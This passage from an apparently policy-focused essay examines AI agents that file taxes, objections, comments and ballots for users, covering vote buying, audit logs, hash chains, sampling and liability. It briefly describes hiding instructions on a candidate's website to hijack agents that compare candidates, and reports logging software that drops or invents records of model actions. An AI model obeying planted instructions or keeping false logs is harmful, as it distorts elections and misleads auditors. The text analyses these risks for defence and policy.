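An AI proxy could give vote buyers the proof they otherwise lack of how someone voted. It would have a record of the voter's preferences and probably a log of the ballot it cast, and the voter could show either to a buyer. The buyer could even send the voter a settings file to install and pay once the agent confirmed it. Deleting the log after the vote would make this harder, but then the voter couldn't check what the agent had done. A human proxy also learns how the voter wants to vote, but that is one person the voter picked, whereas the company that runs an AI proxy might hold the political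 opinions of millions of people.

A prediction of how someone will vote is itself sensitive. Holtdirk and colleagues warn that campaigns could use predicted votes to target advertising, or to discourage people who seem likely to support the other side from voting. Predictions can be useful for these purposes even if they are wrong about some people.

An attacker would also gain more easily from hijacking agents that vote than agents that do Ruth's other tasks. A thief redirecting tax refunds has to alter each return and collect the money, but someone trying to win an election could hide an instruction on a candidate's website, where every agent comparing the candidates would read it. Gudiño-Rosero tested such attacks on models that draft joint statements from many people's opinions, and found that the attacks' success depended on how opinion was divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. The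 company behind a popular agent could do more damage, even by accident, with an update the night before the election. A delegation credential would show only that the voters had authorised the agent, and officials couldn't find and correct the affected ballots afterwards because secret ballots can't be traced to voters.

### Keeping the habit of judging

Even if none of this goes wrong, Ruth might vote less thoughtfully. If her agent handles six measures this year and she is satisfied, she may well let it handle all eight next time. After a few elections she would have little idea whether it still represented her, because she would have stopped forming opinions to compare with its choices.

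Defenders of AI proxies can fairly reply that many people already vote by party label or skip the measures at the bottom of the ballot. Atkinson and Saproza's results suggest that an agent's advice could improve how these people vote. But they can get that benefit without letting the agent vote for them. According to the same study, OpenAI said in 2024 that it had told ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, yet the models the researchers tested usually did so when pressed. Banning all discussion of the ballot would take help away from the people it benefits most, while an agent that opens with a recommendation encourages them to stop thinking.

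Ruth's agent could start with questions instead. If a measure would borrow money to repair the county's bridges, the agent could ask whether she would pay $60 more a year in property tax for the repairs, then give her the best argument on each side before she decides. If she still has no opinion, she can leave the question blank, which an agent trained to complete forms might not suggest. She could then take a printed list of her choices to the polls, since some states restrict phones in the voting booth, and mark the ballot herself.

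## Records, audits and who answers for mistakes

Ruth's tax return, objection and comment each need a record that connects the document to her and to what she agreed to. Her ballot is an exception, because election officials deliberately break its link to her. If an IRS examiner asks two years after she files why she claimed the spare room for the whole year, and she replies that she told her agent to claim only some months, someone who wasn't there has to work out what happened.

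### What the record should contain

| Item | Entry for Ruth's 2026 return | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "File my 2026 return, once, before 15 April", and what she said about the room | The agent's provider, with Ruth's signature |
| Credential | The delegation token, its limits and whether she had revoked it | Her identity provider |
| Agent and model version | Agent 7F3C, the model behind it and the approval rules in force that day | The agent's provider |
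| Sources | The bank's form, her receipts and her answers, each matched to a line of the return | The agent's provider |
| Text shown | The exact screen she saw before she agreed | The app on her phone |
| Approval | Her "yes", the time, and a hash of the finished return | Her identity provider |
| Submission | The return as it arrived | The IRS |
| Receipt | The submission number and the acceptance | The IRS |

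When a client signs Form 8879 electronically, the IRS handbook for e-file providers already requires the tax firm's software to record an image of the signed form, the date and time, the signing method and the result of the identity check. If the client signs remotely, the software must also record her username and IP address. These details help show who signed, but not which document or program supplied a figure on the return.

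Proposed standards for agents have a different gap. The IETF draft *AI-Auth* (2026) lists seven things an audit log must record, including the agent, the person it acts for, the action requested and the decision to allow it. A log could meet this standard by recording that the agent submitted a tax return with permission, but not which bank account was given for the refund. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) finds the same gap in a related draft. Another draft, *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026), would close the gap with a signed record tied to the exact request the agent sent.

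Requiring an exact match can be too strict, because correcting one cent would invalidate Ruth's approval. The IRS lets a tax firm correct a rejected return and resend it without a new signature if total income changes by no more than $50 and the tax or refund by no more than $14. An agent could have the same leeway for small amounts, but not for changes to the bank account.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging an agent's reasoning as well, including plans it rejected. Such a log might show that Ruth's agent considered asking about overnight guests and decided not to. It would be useful evidence, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately explain why it acted.

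When several agents share the work, their records have to be linked. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give the example of a traveller who asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Her own agent, the booking agency's agent or the airline's agent could be at fault. They propose that each participant record its own part under a shared tracking number, with separate entries for the conversation with the user, the actions taken, the authority passed on and any change in permissions. If Ruth's return contained the wrong dividend, these records could show whether the brokerage sent the wrong figure, a second agent misread it or her own agent miscopied it.

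### Tamper-evident logs

A hash chain is a common way to expose later changes to a log. Each entry has a code computed from its own contents and the previous entry's code. Real codes are dozens of characters long. A simplified version with three-digit codes could compute each new code by multiplying the previous one by 3, adding the number in the new entry and keeping the last three digits.

| Entry | Calculation | Code |
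|---|---|---|
| Ruth approves a refund of $1,840 | 0 × 3 + 1840 = 1840 | 840 |
| The refund goes to the account ending 2207 | 840 × 3 + 2207 = 4727 | 727 |
| The agent submits the return at 14:06 | 727 × 3 + 1406 = 3587 | 587 |

If someone later changes the account to one ending 9913, the second code becomes 433 and the third becomes 705, so an auditor who kept the original 587 can tell the log has changed. A forger could beat this simple formula by choosing an account ending 3207, which gives the same codes. With real hash functions, finding such a match is practically impossible.

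The auditor needs to have kept its own copy of the 587, because if the agent's provider has the only copy, it can change the account, recompute every code and produce a chain that passes the check.

A hash chain also can't reveal an entry that was false or missing from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on the software that runs an AI model, carries out its actions and writes the log. They made one such program leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in 14 others, and all 28 false records passed the hash chain check. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. One widely used program, running unmodified, left out actions the model had requested in 19 of 28 runs.

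Reading a log carefully doesn't help much in finding alterations. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 logs, and a human panel noticed 37% of the changes and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered logs. Comparing the log with a second one kept outside the program worked far better, and in one test it caught 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

Civic acts are easier to audit because the agency can keep the second log. If Ruth's agent recorded one submission and the IRS received two, comparing the logs would reveal the extra submission. But the IRS has no record of what appeared on her phone, so someone other than the agent's provider should also record her approval.

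Zhao illustrates why with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends with an attachment. For one email, three separately kept logs agree on the recipient and the file. For another, the only sign of approval is a confirmation logged by the agent's own chat window, and the server that issues permissions has no matching entry. If the server's log is complete, that email disproves the firm's claim. Nobody can judge a third email, because the server lost its log for that hour. Proving the claim would be much harder, since the firm would need evidence that no email went unrecorded. An examiner should likewise treat "user confirmed" in a provider's log as the provider's claim, not as proof that Ruth agreed.

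### Who keeps the record, and for how long

Ruth could keep the whole record herself, but she might lose it, and the IRS might suspect her of editing it. Her agent's provider has most of the details, but it has a reason to hide its own mistakes. It would be sensible to keep the full record in storage that Ruth controls, where the provider can add entries but not change existing ones. The IRS would keep the submission and receipt, and an independent party would keep only the latest hash. Kühlewind and Birkholz also favour an independent recorder. They acknowledge that their design fails if all the parties collude, or if a service refuses to record what it received.

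Tax firms must keep a signed Form 8879 for three years from the return's due date or the date the IRS received the return, whichever is later. They must keep their copy of the return and the IRS's acceptance only until the end of the calendar year.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires organisations using them to keep the logs for at least six months. According to Zhao, the logging duty applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The duty may not cover Ruth's agent, because the high-risk classification depends on the use, and the Act doesn't place a deployer's duties on someone using AI for personal purposes. Six months would also be too short for a return filed in April that an examiner questions two years later. It would make more sense to keep each record for as long as somebody can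 challenge the civic act it documents, and then delete it.

Deletion matters because a full record contains a lot about a person's life, such as Paul's lease, his lost job and who cooks his meals in the record of his food-stamp application. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends redacting sensitive inputs and restricting access by purpose. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests giving each kind of reader a different view. An auditor would see versions and permissions, while someone affected by an action would see only the part involving them. Paul's flatmate could then check his own wages on the application without reading the rest.

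Giving an outsider only a hash hides the contents, but Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that it still reveals when something happened. Using the same tracking number for a person across services could also let someone piece together her activities.

Hashing a ballot does little to keep it secret. Ruth's ballot has two contests and eight measures. If each offers two choices or a blank, there are 3^10, or 59,049, ways to complete it. A computer could hash all of them in under a second and find the match. Adding a secret random number before hashing would prevent this, but Ruth could then use the number to prove her vote to someone who was paying for it. The record of a vote should therefore show only that she voted, which election offices already record. If she marks the ballot herself after getting advice from an agent, the provider doesn't need to keep the conversation for an audit.

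### Sampling after the fact, or confirming first

An agency can check for unauthorised filings by asking a random sample of the people named on filings whether they authorised them. If a share v of filings is unauthorised, the probability that n truthful answers include at least one denial is 1 − (1 − v)^n. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service, which inspects meat, uses the same formula (*Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities*, 2020). If 1% of filings are unauthorised, the chance of finding none is 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at 299 answers.

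| Share unauthorised | Answers needed for a 95% chance of finding one | People to contact if half reply | People to contact if about 3% reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 58 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 118 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 10,300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 103,000 |

The last column uses the South Coast air district's reply rate of five in 172. The formula assumes a very large batch of filings, and a small one needs fewer answers. If five of 500 objections are unauthorised, 225 answers are enough. GAO publishes tables for batches of about this size.

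If all 299 people sampled confirm their filings, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are unauthorised. In a million filings, that could still leave nearly 10,000 unauthorised filings. This holds only if people who reply resemble those who don't, and if the people themselves are answering. An agent can answer email, so the agency should contact at least some of the sample by letter or phone.

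Requiring owners to confirm objections before an office accepts them can stop more unauthorised filings than sampling, but it can also cause people to lose valid objections. Suppose Ruth's county receives 10,000 objections, 100 of them unauthorised. Checking a sample of 299 would find about three and leave the other 97 in place. Asking all 10,000 owners to confirm first could stop all 100, as long as nobody confirmed a filing they knew nothing about. But if 5% of the genuine objectors missed the message, 495 people would lose valid objections. The county could prevent most of these losses by treating an objection as filed on the day it arrives and giving the owner 30 days to confirm it.

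The South Coast district is considering a system that requires human verification of comments, according to Planning Magazine. An agency using such a system would still have reason to check a sample of comments, because people may confirm comments without reading them and software may confirm for them.

### How far a mistake can be undone

How much an act needs to be checked beforehand depends partly on what a person can do about a mistake afterwards. The four acts below are listed from easiest to hardest to undo.

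| Act | How to undo it | What remains | Checking needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax return | File an amended return, which taxpayers can generally now do electronically | Interest, possible penalties and the original sworn statement | Ruth confirms personal facts one by one and copied figures in groups |
| Benefit claim or valuation objection | Withdraw it before the decision; afterwards, repay any benefit wrongly received | A debt, or a missed deadline for a correct claim | The claimant confirms the facts and separately approves giving up any right |
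| Comment on a proposed rule | Correct it before the docket closes; afterwards, ask the agency to remove or anonymise it | A decision that the comment may have influenced | The person chooses a side and reads the whole text |
| Ballot | Nothing works once officials have counted it | The vote, and possibly the result | The voter makes every choice and checks the marked ballot |

The South Coast case shows that correcting a comment late can do little. Campaigners first asked for an official investigation eight months after the board's vote. Even if investigators proved that many of the emails were forged, the board would still have to take the rules up again.

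Acts on the same website can also differ in how easily they can be undone. Ruth can withdraw her objection with a click, but she needs the county's agreement or a legal argument to undo the waiver.

Ruth should spend longer checking the waiver than her tax return because she can't undo the waiver, even though an error on it would involve less money in the first year. As a rough calculation, suppose her agent has a 2% chance of making a $1,200 error on the return, and she could recover 90% of the money by amending it. Her average unrecoverable loss is 0.02 × $1,200 × 0.1, or $2.40. If her time is worth $25 an hour and checking catches every error, that justifies about six minutes of checking. The waiver leaves her valuation $40,000 too high, which costs her $400 a year at a 1% tax rate. With the same 2% risk and no way to undo it, her average loss is $8 in the first year alone, which justifies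 about 19 minutes.

This calculation alone can't set the rules. Ruth has to examine her return before signing it, however little it would cost to amend. The calculation also counts only her own losses. A mistaken comment or vote does her almost no harm, so under this formula she would check those least, even though the result affects other people.

### Who bears the loss

If the software is legally Ruth's tool, the waiver binds her and she bears the $400 a year unless she can recover it from someone else, most obviously her agent's provider. The provider might argue that the agent caused the harm autonomously, but section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred that defence since January 2026 for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system.

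The provider could still argue that Ruth's vague instruction caused the loss, or that nobody could have foreseen it. The ban also covers users, so Ruth couldn't blame her agent's autonomy if it harmed a neighbour. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence when it analysed the bill in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Its analysis cites Air Canada, which tried a version of the defence and had to pay its customer $812.02. Two business groups objected that the ban might also exclude evidence about causation and other people's fault. The final law expressly preserves evidence about causation and foreseeability, which answers most of that objection.

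Removing a defence doesn't give Ruth a claim. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects people to argue that an agent was defectively designed because it didn't require human approval for high-stakes actions, or that its maker failed to warn of its limits. Ruth could say that a pause before any waiver would have been a cheap and obvious safeguard. But US courts have generally used product liability for injuries and damaged property, leaving purely financial losses to contract law. Her contract with the provider probably disclaims responsibility for errors. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that a contract between two businesses doesn't bind consumers, but Ruth accepted these terms herself. A court might refuse to enforce an unfair term, though a lawsuit could easily cost more than she would recover.

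Ruth would have a better chance against a tax firm that had used an agent on her behalf. The IRS holds such a firm responsible for every electronic return it originates, even when an employee signs for it, and she could sue her accountant for carelessness. Software makers may sometimes face similar claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed against a company whose software screened job applicants, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent.

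Government agencies are often immune from damages claims, so Ruth's practical remedy against the county is to have the waiver cancelled. Her best evidence would be a credential that excluded waivers.

The law firm Baker McKenzie found in mid-2026 that few US court decisions mention AI agents explicitly. No reported decision appears to settle who pays when an agent files a binding government form without its user's approval. The closest cases involve court papers with AI-invented citations, and judges have penalised the people who signed those papers.

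Frankfurt Kurnit suggests asking who was in the best position to prevent the harm. Under that test, Ruth should bear the loss if she gave the agent false facts about her spare room, and the provider should bear it if the agent invented those facts or gave up her appeal without asking her. A tax firm should bear the loss if it failed to resend a rejected return. Courts can apply the test only if the records show which of these happened.

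### Registering the companies behind the agents

Few people will sue over $400 a year, even if thousands have lost that much to the same fault. A regulator could act for all of them, but it would first need to know which company was responsible. South warns that a common method for connecting agents to services lets software register itself without naming any developer or organisation.

The IRS has long avoided this problem in electronic filing by allowing only authorised providers to take part. An authorised tax firm must verify clients' identities, give them complete copies of their returns and keep the required records. It must submit each return within three days of having everything it needs and, on request, tell the client the date the IRS accepted it. The IRS (2026) announced in January that its rules now also classify companies that resell tax software as service providers. This matters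 for AI agents because their sellers often build on another company's product.

Governments could use the same model for companies whose agents submit binding forms. Each company would register its legal name and the key its agents use to identify themselves. It would also keep audit records and report serious faults. It could post a bond, so that Ruth could recover a few hundred dollars without a lawsuit. The agency could suspend a company whose agents kept signing waivers without asking.

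Licensing would go further by requiring an agent to pass a test before it could file anything. The IRS would probably need new legislation for this, because *Loving v. IRS* stopped it from imposing exams on human preparers under its existing powers. A test result also goes out of date when the company changes its model, so the agency would have to retest after major updates.

A licence could even leave users worse off. SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would have required courts to presume that a developer was not liable for harm if a private body had certified its AI. Ruth would have had to overcome that presumption, even though the certificate did not cover how the agent handled her waiver. Certification could instead be a condition for filing, with no effect on liability.

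The main objection to both registration and licensing is that they favour large companies. If compliance costs $200,000 a year, a company with 10 million users pays two cents per user, while one with 5,000 users pays $40. Small developers might leave the market, and the companies that remain might be those with the most commercial interests to put ahead of their users' interests. The rules could also shut out people who run free software on their own computers.

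Electronic tax filing offers a model for reducing these costs. One-person tax practices transmit returns through larger companies' software, and a small agent developer could likewise use a registered company's signing and logging service. The developer would then depend on that company's prices and goodwill, so the rules should stop registered companies from refusing rivals without good reason. Agencies could also make registration free, scale the bond to the number of filings, and exempt people who file their own forms with their own software. Larger companies would still have an advantage, but most of the remaining cost would come from keeping records, which any company that files binding forms for other people should do anyway.

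Companies whose agents only explain forms or help write comments shouldn't have to register. These agents can still make serious mistakes, but the user has a chance to catch them before submitting anything. Requiring a government licence to help someone criticise a proposed rule would also restrict political speech.
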